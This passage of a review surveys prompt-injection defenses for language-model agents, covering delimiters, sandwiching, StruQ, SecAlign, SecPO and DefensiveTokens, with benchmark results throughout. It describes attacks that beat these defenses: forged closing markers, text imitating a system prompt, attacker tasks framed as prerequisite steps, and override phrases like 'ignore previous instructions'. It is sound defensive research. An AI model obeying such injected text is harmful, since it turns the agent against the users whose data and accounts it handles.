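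*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports similar sensitivity on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The researchers tried about 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the delimiter in the prompt. Across four models, the gap between the best and worst choice ranged from 16 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 29 points in Gemma 2 9B. The best choice was a line break for Llama 3.1 8B and an exclamation mark for the other three.

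Hines and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between marking characters in their tests. A developer who changes the model or the marker should still measure accuracy on harmless documents again, since a drop in successful attacks could simply mean that the model reads all text less well.

### Randomized delimiters

Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that the whole system prompt will leak, and therefore to generate a new marker for each request. If the marker consists of *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker who guesses once succeeds with probability

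1 / N^k

With 30 possible characters and a marker five characters long, the chance is about 1 in 24 million.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a simpler version called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. The software picks a pair of separators at random from a fixed list and puts them around the user's input. It also picks one of several system prompts and inserts the chosen separators into it, so that the model can tell where the input begins and ends.

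However, the list is public because it is part of the open-source code. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) points out that an attacker can study the separators on it, or learn one from a reply and reuse it. The paper proposes generating a fresh separator for each request from a nonce, a value that the software uses only once. An attacker who knows how the software generates separators still cannot predict the next one without the nonce.

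Randomizing the closing marker makes an attacker very unlikely to write the correct one, but an incorrect marker may still work. An ordinary program compares two strings exactly and rejects any mismatch, while a language model may accept a marker that merely looks like the end of the data.

### Repeating the task after the data

Another defense, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the software adds a user message after every tool response to remind the model of the original task. In the email example, the model would read the request for a summary, then the email, then the request again before replying.

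Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text helps against forged closing markers in a different way from randomization. A forged marker may make the attacker's instruction look like a new request from the user, but the user's real request still comes after it. Willison's owl demonstration worked by making the assigned task look complete, and repeating the task would make it clear that the summary still has to be written.

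In an experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues found that a description of prompt injection worked better as a defense when it came after the email than before it. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time without the description, 98.2% with it before the email, and 63.4% with it after. Adding one example after the email as well lowered the rate to 19.8%. But with defensive text after the email, the quality score for harmless summaries fell from 0.29 to as low as 0.12. This is only indirect evidence for sandwiching, because the defensive text was a warning and didn't repeat the task.

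The earlier findings about the ends of instructions may explain why repeating the task reduces attacks. If a model summarizes each instruction at its last token, the repetition creates a new summary of the user's request just before the reply. But these experiments measured only the model's replies, so they cannot show whether this happens.

### Attacks that leave the markers alone

Randomized delimiters make markers harder to forge, and sandwiching makes it harder to replace the user's task. An attack that neither forges markers nor replaces the task can get past both defenses. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) studied such an attack on models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The attacker's text left the task unchanged but supplied false criteria for classification. The attack reversed 92.7% of Qwen3-4B's correct spam decisions without a defense and 94.2%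 with sandwiching.

Sandwiching reduced the success rate of an attack that tried to override the task from 100.0% to 79.0% for spam and from 55.2% to 30.5% for toxic comments. Another attack, which moved gradually from the original topic to the attacker's, succeeded every time with or without sandwiching.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test of randomized markers, a public contest in which teams sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message without the user's permission. The version with spotlighting put delimiters with random suffixes around the emails and replaced the spaces with a short random string. The teams knew how spotlighting worked but not the exact delimiters.

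At the contest's hardest level, the attacker's email had to turn up in a search and then make the assistant send out a confidential profit forecast. Of the teams that attempted this against GPT-4o-mini with spotlighting, 52.9% eventually succeeded. Teams could submit as many emails as they liked, so this is not the success rate of a single attack. The contest had no comparable level without a defense, which makes it hard to say how much spotlighting helped.

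One successful email in the contest read like a message from a stressed colleague who needed a favor, though the defense it beat may not have been spotlighting. The email contained no markers, so random delimiters would not have made it harder to write.

The other model in the contest, Phi-3-medium, seemed much safer with spotlighting. Almost no attacks on it succeeded when the prompt contained many emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process the complex formatting properly, and they consider GPT-4o-mini the more realistic test. As with the empty replies from Gemini, a low attack success rate may partly reflect a model's difficulty with its task.

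### Results on recent agents

An agent may make many tool calls to complete one task, and an attack can arrive with any of the results. Dhouib and colleagues tested sandwiching and spotlighting on two open models, Gemma 4 12B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, as baselines for a defense of their own. Their version of spotlighting was delimiting alone, with double angle brackets around each tool response. They used three benchmarks: InjecAgent, which mostly tests single responses to prepared inputs; AgentDojo, where agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel planning; and AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defenses. These are the success rates:

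| Model | Defense | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 1.0% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemma | Sandwiching | 0.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma | Delimiting | 1.1% | 43.9% | 54.6% |
| Nemotron | None | 26.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron | Sandwiching | 7.0% | 6.3% | 11.9% |
| Nemotron | Delimiting | 28.0% | 11.4% | 17.5% |

Delimiting did not clearly reduce attacks on either model. The increase for Gemma on AgentDojo may be partly due to chance. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that AgentDojo contains 949 combinations of task and attack, so a rate near 40% has a margin of error of at least three points. Sandwiching clearly helped Nemotron but did little for Gemma on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. *SecOPD* used sandwiching as an extra layer of protection when testing its own trained defense on AgentDojo, so the attack success rates from that test reflect both defenses.

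*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found equally little benefit from delimiting in two commercial models. The study grouped the AgentDyn tasks by how much the user leaves open. A request can specify everything, leave out details such as an amount or a recipient, or tell the agent to do whatever an email or file asks. The study used both fixed attacks and attacks that another model revised using the success rates of earlier versions.

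| Model | What the request leaves open | Fixed attacks, no defense | Fixed attacks, delimiting | Adaptive attacks, delimiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | 23.6% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Details | 58.0% | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The action itself | 73.7% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 20.6% | 31.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Details | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
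| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The action itself | 57.0% | 57.0% | 59.6% |

The user's request mattered far more than the delimiters did. If the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the developer's rule against obeying anything between the delimiters conflicts with the task. The agent has to decide which instructions in the email the user meant, and the delimiters don't help because they surround all of them.

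Some newer models resist the fixed attacks without any marking. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defense. So a low attack success rate for such a model with delimiters is weak evidence that the delimiters helped.

Both studies tested only delimiting, so their results don't show that datamarking or encoding would fail on the same agents. They do suggest that the halving of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't reliably predict how delimiters affect later models.

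The defenses also made the agents less useful in some cases. Sandwiching lowered Gemma's score on BFCL, a benchmark of harmless tool use, from 57.0% to 33.0%, and Nemotron's from 30.0% to 19.0%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, Nemotron's score fell from 21.3% to 12.9%. One possible reason is that the agent sees a new user message after every tool response and may mistake it for a new request, even if it has already done part of the work.

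Delimiting usually reduced task completion less. Without attacks, Gemma completed 80.4% of the AgentDojo tasks with delimiters and 84.5% without them. During attacks, it completed the user's task 55.8% of the time with delimiters and 64.0% without. On AgentDyn without attacks, Gemma scored 61.7% both with and without delimiters. Some of those tasks require an agent to follow legitimate instructions in a tool response, so a model that strictly applied the developer's rule should have failed them. Since the attack success rate hardly changed either, Gemma seems to have mostly ignored the rule.

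## Does training on reserved delimiter tokens make the boundary hold?

In spotlighting, the prompt includes a sentence explaining what the markers mean. A more thorough defense has three parts. The developer reserves tokens that mark where instructions end and data begins, a filter removes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, and training teaches the model to follow only instructions on the trusted side of them. The first two parts are ordinary software and can be exact, but the third is learned behavior, and most successful attacks on these defenses have exploited its weaknesses. Trained models resist fixed attacks very well, but adaptive attacks have broken most of them.

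### StruQ

Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to language models. The application supplies the instruction and the data as two inputs, and software called the front-end joins them in a fixed format. Sizhe Chen, the first author, also led the work on the later defenses SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, DefensiveTokens and SecPO.

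The format comes from Alpaca, an earlier model whose prompts label each part with three hash marks, a word such as "instruction", and a colon. StruQ replaces these labels with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for the colon, and one each for "instruction", "input" and "response". The front-end deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string can join the characters on either side into another. It also deletes double hash marks, because attacks that used them in place of the reserved token had some success.

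Chen and colleagues gave each reserved token the input vector of the text it replaced. Without this, fine-tuning was not enough for the model to learn what the tokens meant. They then fine-tuned two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on the following mix:

- Half of the examples were ordinary instructions with correct answers.
- In a quarter, the data ended with an instruction from another example.
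- In a quarter, the data contained a fake answer and then an instruction from another example, with made-up delimiters around them.

Examples without any data stayed unchanged. The correct answer always responded only to the real instruction, and training minimized the usual loss,

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where *x* is the whole input, including any injection, and y_w is the correct answer. In the email example, y_w would report the delivery and ignore the sentence about the bank statement.

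The injected instructions came from the same dataset as the real ones, so the model could not learn to recognize them by their topic or tone. An earlier defense, BIPIA, had trained on handwritten attacks instead. Attacks that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 5% of the time on BIPIA's test set but 54% on StruQ's.

The main test of StruQ used 208 examples, and the injected sentence usually told the model to print one fixed word. These are the success rates:

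| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer with similar delimiters (best variant) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text that another model wrote and revised | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Gradient-based attack | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The gradient-based attack, GCG, is white-box, meaning the attacker needs the model's weights. StruQ was much less effective against GCG than against handwritten attacks, none of which succeeded more than 2% of the time. The first attack in the table still succeeded 85% of the time on Llama when the defense was plain quotation marks around the data instead of StruQ. StruQ did not noticeably change the quality of Llama's answers but slightly lowered that of Mistral's.

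The filter and reserved tokens prevent exact forgeries of the delimiters, but the model's resistance to other attacks comes mainly from training. Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model with Alpaca's plain-text labels, while the filter still removed double hash marks. The best fake-answer attack succeeded 1% of the time, the same as with all five reserved tokens. The reserved tokens did improve the model's answers, which beat a reference model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the plain-text labels. In another test, with plain-text labels and no filter, training alone reduced the success rate of the best of six handwritten attacks from 41% to 0%. None of those six used the real delimiters, which is the attack the filter has to stop.

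### SecAlign

StruQ's loss makes the correct answer more likely, but it does not directly make the attacker's answer less likely. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a model can write V^L different replies of length *L*, so raising the probability of one may have little effect on another. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained models on pairs of responses to the same injected input *x*. The preferred response, y_w, answers the real instruction, and the rejected response, y_l, obeys the injected one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training models on human preferences:

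L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability assigned by a copy frozen before this training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the rejected response e^20 times less likely and leaves the preferred one unchanged. The expression in parentheses becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

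SecAlign needs no human judgments because each injected instruction comes from another training example, whose correct answer can serve as the rejected response. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected responses to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

The strongest automated attacks succeeded against SecAlign 1% of the time on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and 8% on that of Llama 3 8B, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. SecAlign does not work this well on every model. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to four models and attacked them with GCG, using the same injected sentence. The attack succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B but 81.7% on Falcon3 7B.

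### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only between instructions and data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, introduced in 2024, ranks several roles, with tool outputs at the bottom. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI deployed this training in GPT-4o mini but did not publish an implementation, so outside researchers can test only the finished model.

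Results vary widely. *SecAlign* put the real instruction in the user's message and the injected one in the output of a dummy tool. An attack that told GPT-4o mini to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 1% of the time.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that combined several handwritten tricks, using many different injected tasks. On two benchmarks, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on the attacker's tasks, close to the 0.71 and 0.73 it scored on such tasks without attacks.

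Part of the difference may come from the stronger attack and the more varied tasks. The role that holds the data also matters, because an injected instruction in the user's message has the same rank as the real one, so neither takes priority under the hierarchy.

### Tests with more varied injections

Jia and colleagues noted that the evidence for StruQ and SecAlign rested mainly on one injected sentence, the order to print a fixed word. They retested the released Llama 3 8B versions with a wide range of injected tasks. One benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, has seven kinds of language task, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. The other, MMLU-PI, has exam questions. The table shows the models' average scores on the attacker's tasks:

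| Attack | Benchmark | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | OpenPromptInjection | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Handwritten | MMLU-PI | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GCG | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GCG | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GCG, adapted to the defense | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG, adapted to the defense | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

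Both defenses still worked well against the handwritten attacks. Some of these attacks' remaining success on MMLU-PI may be accidental, since a model that gets the user's question wrong can happen to choose the attacker's answer. But GCG succeeded far more often than in the original tests. The adapted version imitated the reserved tokens with similar ordinary tokens that the filter does not remove. The GCG tests covered only 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second, so small differences in those rows mean little.

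The defenses also made the models less capable. StruQ's answers were judged better than those of the undefended Llama 3 8B only 21.6% of the time, and SecAlign's 36.4%, while equal quality would give about 50%. Accuracy on the exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34 with SecAlign. The original studies did not reveal these losses because they compared each model's answers with those of a much older model, against which defended and undefended models did about equally well.

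### Meta-SecAlign

The loss was greater still in agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last instead of learning to use the delimiters, a problem known as shortcut learning. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction may be the user's request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply.

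Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses the undefended model's own responses as training answers, to avoid changing the model's style unnecessarily. With these answers, the model completed 15.5% of tasks when the training injections were always at the end and 84.5% when their position varied. The model trained with varied positions did better than the undefended model, partly because the undefended model often failed to produce a working tool call. Other models did not show this improvement.

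Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. Both figures include sandwiching.

A model could achieve such rates by disregarding any command it finds in data, which would make it useless for editing or translating commands. Chen and colleagues tested for this by asking the model to reword commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. This suggests that training taught the model to treat commands as text rather than just skip them. However, GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time in a test with the fixed-word sentence, and the researchers say prompt injection is not solved.

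### Adaptive attacks on many defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, such as reinforcement learning or an automated search, without trying to limit the computing power used. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

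| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | At most 2% | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The tests differ, so the rows do not show which defense is best. StruQ's figure for fixed attacks comes from its original evaluation.

Most of the attacks found by reinforcement learning against trained defenses imitated a system prompt in ordinary text. They did not need the reserved tokens, so a filter for those exact tokens would not have stopped them. The model treated the text as authoritative because it sounded like a system prompt, even though it was in the part of the input reserved for data. A successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request does little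 against this attack because the attacker does not ask the model to abandon that request.

In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants as a group succeeded in every one. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) also used a white-box attack on the models' attention to break StruQ and SecAlign up to 70% of the time.

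Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier research on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave the classifiers little protection against new ones. Only adversarial training, which creates strong new attacks against the classifier as it trains, made them meaningfully more robust.

### SecPO and adversarial training

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, applied adversarial training to prompt injection and also corrected a flaw in the DPO loss. DPO keeps the new model close to the old one on injected inputs, but the old model obeys injections. An ideal model would respond to an injected input as the old model responds to the same input without the injection:

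π_ideal(y | x_injected) = π_ref(y | x_clean)

No one has such a model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute because the researchers create each injected input from a clean one. SecPO therefore replaces the injected input with the clean one wherever the old model appears in the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_injected) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_injected) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] )

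In the email example, DPO compares the new model's probability of forwarding the bank statement with the old model's probability after reading the attacker's sentence. If the old model usually obeyed, this is a low standard. SecPO instead uses the old model's probability when the email contains no attack, which should be close to zero.

For any one example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model's weights in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder when the injection had a large effect on the old model. With the same training data, SecPO lowered the log probability of the rejected responses to about −700, compared with about −400 for DPO.

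In adversarial training, an attacker model writes injections, the model in training responds, and a judge scores the results. The attacker uses the scores to improve its next attempts, and the strongest of up to 240 injections goes into the training data. Adversarial training reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks, compared with Meta-SecAlign. Using the SecPO loss instead of DPO reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

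The researchers tested the trained Qwen3.6-27B with an adaptive attack from Nasr and colleagues. The attacker had 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task and succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate under any of the three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The trained model showed no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

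These results are much better than those of earlier trained defenses under adaptive attack. But they come from the defense's own developers, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

### Current commercial models

Chen and colleagues report that their model matches the security of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same 800-attempt test, although GPT-5.5 is at least 100 times larger and has several other defenses. However, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes an automated attacker that reliably broke OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained this attacker against a varied group of agents as they learned to defend themselves, and it found more successful attacks than human testers did. Matching GPT-5.5 against 800 attempts by one method therefore doesn't show that a model can resist a better attacker.

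OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it described in July 2026 as its most robust model against prompt injection so far. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, which makes this adversarial training on a far larger scale than academic researchers can afford.

The *Meta-SecAlign* study also tested commercial models, with the injected text in the output of a tool. These are the success rates for fixed attacks:

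| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| WASP (web navigation, attacker's task completed) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| SEP (extra instructions in ordinary text) | 52.6% | 74.6% |

Most SEP instructions are harmless, such as a request to name the main use of a bed. SEP was also a harder test, because the researchers tried six versions of each attack and counted a success if any worked. Even so, the gap is hard to explain if the models treat tool output as having no authority. They may instead have learned to resist the kinds of action that attackers usually want from agents, while still answering a harmless question wherever it appears.

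### The value of partial protection

Defenders reply that a lower success rate is useful even without a guarantee, and that white-box attacks are a worst case. *SecAlign* notes that real attackers typically lack access to a model's weights, and Pandya and colleagues concede that their assumption of full knowledge is often unrealistic. GCG also requires many queries to the model, about 256,000 for each example according to *StruQ*. Its output is usually gibberish, which *SecPO* says a simple classifier can detect.

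This is a good answer to the GCG results, but it only partly answers Nasr and colleagues. Their attack on Meta-SecAlign searched for ordinary text without needing gradients, but it needed many attempts and feedback on each one, which someone who emails a stranger's assistant may not get. But an attacker can practice on a private copy of an open model, or on an account with the same commercial product, and then send only the version that worked.

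Many real attackers will not make that effort. Nasr and colleagues also broke detectors, but say that detectors have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks. The same argument applies to StruQ and SecAlign, which stop nearly all simple handwritten attacks.

The benefit depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, this would fall to about 1%. Real attempts are not independent, so a test that allows many attempts on each task is more informative than this calculation.

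### DefensiveTokens

A model can gain much of the same protection without any change to its weights. In the DefensiveTokens study, Chen and colleagues added five new reserved tokens at the very start of the input. They used StruQ's loss and its method of creating training examples, but adjusted only the tokens' input vectors:

L(t) = −log p(y | [t; x])

Here *t* stands for the five vectors, *x* for the rest of the input and *y* for the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 entries, so training adjusts about 20,000 numbers and leaves the model's 8 billion weights unchanged. A developer can include the tokens when an application handles untrusted text. Without them, the model behaves exactly as before.

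With DefensiveTokens, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on a benchmark of 31,000 examples, averaged over four models. The same attacks succeeded 0.20% to 0.51% of the time against methods that retrain the model, and more than 11% of the time against defenses that add text to the prompt. Against GCG, DefensiveTokens reduced the average success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%, while the retrained models averaged between 29% and 38%.

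In some models, a single token was enough. These are the success rates of handwritten attacks with the fixed-word sentence:

| Model | No added token | One token | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.6% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

One token can thus change how a model treats every instruction that follows. Because the token comes first, its hidden states are the same for every input, so it cannot be a hub. All later tokens can attend to it, so it works more like a switch. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the start is the best place because tokens there can attend to everything after them. When they put a single token at the end of the input instead, no attacks succeeded, but only 10.7% of the answers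 beat a reference model's, compared with 28.4% for a token at the start.

Ordinary delimiters probably do not have this much influence, because the optimized vectors are far larger than those of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of their entries add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for ordinary tokens. An attacker cannot type anything with such a vector, and a developer cannot get the same effect by choosing better words. But GCG uses only ordinary tokens and still succeeded about half the time, so text later in the input can override the optimized vectors' effect.

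Because the weights stay the same, the model must already be able to separate the real instruction from the injected one, and the added tokens make it act on the difference. It might distinguish them by their delimiters, or only by their order, since the real instruction comes first. Researchers could test this by putting the untrusted text before the user's instruction, with the correct role tag on each. If the model still followed the user, it would have to be using the tags or the content of the text, because following the first instruction would now mean obeying the attacker.

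## Do models tell who is speaking from the role tags?

Role tags, wording, and position in the prompt all affect how models process a message. In several open models, wording and position matter more than the tag, and an attacker can often control both. This helps explain why models obey text from the wrong source, although some models follow such instructions even when they can identify the source.

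### Telling roles apart or recognizing attacks

Most tests cannot show whether a model resists prompt injection by telling roles apart or by recognizing attacks, because they always put the attack in the less trusted role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by moving one sentence between roles. They wrote system prompts for bots in ten fields, such as finance and law, each with a rule to refuse certain requests. The user made one of those requests. The sentence they moved told the model to ignore the constraints, and they put it either at the end of the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

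The two prompts differ only in which side of the role tags the sentence is on. But a model that respects roles should refuse more often when the sentence comes from the user, because developers can lift their own rules.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning it on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. Security training had made refusals almost independent of who was speaking, probably because the model had learned to refuse whenever it saw an order to ignore the rules. The test had only 50 examples, with ten replies to each prompt, and OpenAI's own training may work better than this imitation.

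### Two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues trained a model only on harmless examples and tested it on attacks, so that it could not succeed by memorizing attacks. They wrote about 2,300 training examples in which the user's message could be read as either data or a request. In one, the system prompt is an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", but a model that mistook the data for an instruction would answer the user's question.

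In the tests, the system prompt told the model to check a password. The attacks came from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, and tried to extract the system prompt or to make the model grant access. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B responded correctly:

| Attack | Before training | After training | With trained delimiters | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (Gandalf, summarizing) | 10% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
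| Extraction (Gandalf, ignoring instructions) | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Extraction (Tensor Trust) | 4% | 33% | 35% | 96% |
| Granting access (Tensor Trust) | 4% | 33% | 32% | 72% |

Training helped a lot, but the model still failed on some simple attacks, such as a user's request for a grammar check. Similar tasks had appeared in the system prompts during training, so the model may have been using the type of task to identify the system's instruction. To check this, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The replies hardly changed, so the model was carrying out the same text regardless of its role tag. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with replies that still followed the system message, produced the improvements in the last column.

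The retrained model had another shortcut. It failed much more often when the system prompt began with general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. In a test where the user's message tried to make the model start its reply with a particular word, the first insertion lowered accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction lowered accuracy much less.

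The extra sentences might have mattered because of their meaning or because they moved the main instruction further from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted blank tokens instead. In another version, they left the text alone and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Both changes gradually weakened the main instruction. The model apparently gave special authority to whatever came first and treated all later instructions equally. The researchers suspect that this is easy to learn because models already mark the first tokens strongly, as attention sinks, whereas role delimiters are much rarer in pretraining text.

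Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the delimiters by also training the input vectors of the two reserved tokens around each role name during fine-tuning. This barely helped, changing accuracy by at most three points in Llama 3 8B and five in Gemma 2 9B. Their position-enhanced fine-tuning, which widens the gap between the position numbers of system and user text, usually helped more.

However, the rest of the fine-tuning changed only the query and key matrices, so it could alter which tokens a head attends to but not how the head turns a token's hidden state into a value vector. More extensive training might therefore make the delimiters more effective.

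Both shortcuts predicted the role correctly in the training data. SecAlign also learned a shortcut, which was to ignore whichever instruction came last. Adding examples can remove one shortcut, but the model may then learn another.

### Conflicts between the system and the user

Finished chat models also vary widely in how much authority they give the system role. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements that a program can check, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. When there was no conflict, each model met the requirements at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

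These rates do not show what the tags contributed, since a model might simply prefer the earlier or later of two instructions. The researchers therefore also put both requirements in the user's message, and calculated

system authority delta = S − D

where *S* is how often the model follows the instruction in the system prompt and *D* is how often it follows the same instruction when both are in the user's message and that one comes first. A positive value means that the system role adds authority.

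The delta was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, +0.20 for GPT-OSS-20B and +0.19 for a small Gemma 4 model. It was close to zero for an even smaller Gemma 4 model and for Gemma 3 27B, whose chat template has no separate system role. It was −0.15 for Qwen2.5 7B, and −0.26 and −0.29 for two Llama models. The system role therefore made an instruction stronger in three of the eight models and weaker in three others.

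Plain words about authority can influence a model more than role tags do. Zeng (2025) reports in *Who is In Charge?* that Geng and colleagues found models often ignored system prompts but followed an instruction attributed to a CEO over one attributed to an intern. To find out why, Zeng measured how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed, through attention, to the first token of Llama 3.1 8B's reply.

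The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When the user's message attributed one instruction to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority, the majority's contributed at least as much in 71.0%. Yet the two instructions pushed the reply in opposite directions in 25.6% of prompts when they came from the system and the user, compared with 16.4% when they were attributed to a majority and a minority. The model's attention heads thus reflected the conflict between roles but rarely gave the system's instruction at least as much weight as the user's. The measure covers only direct contributions to one token, so it may miss influence that passes through other tokens.

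### Measuring roles inside the model

A model may obey the wrong instruction because it misidentifies who wrote it, or because it identifies the writer correctly but doesn't follow the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues argue that the main problem is misidentification, which they call role confusion. Their evidence comes from the role probes trained on identical web text under different tags.

For each model, they used 250 passages and trained a probe at each layer to calculate the probability of each role *r* from a token's hidden state **h**:

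P(r | **h**) = exp(**w**_r · **h** + b_r) / Σ_s exp(**w**_s · **h** + b_s)

The sum runs over all roles *s*, and the probe learns a vector **w** and a number *b* for each. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role Userness, and that of the model's own chain of thought CoTness. They trained the probes only on the tokens of the passages, not the tags. Otherwise, a probe could have recognized a tag from its own text, without showing whether the tag affected anything else.

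They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which GPT-OSS-20B had written out its reasoning before each reply. These are the average scores for the reasoning text:

| Tags in the conversation | CoTness |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

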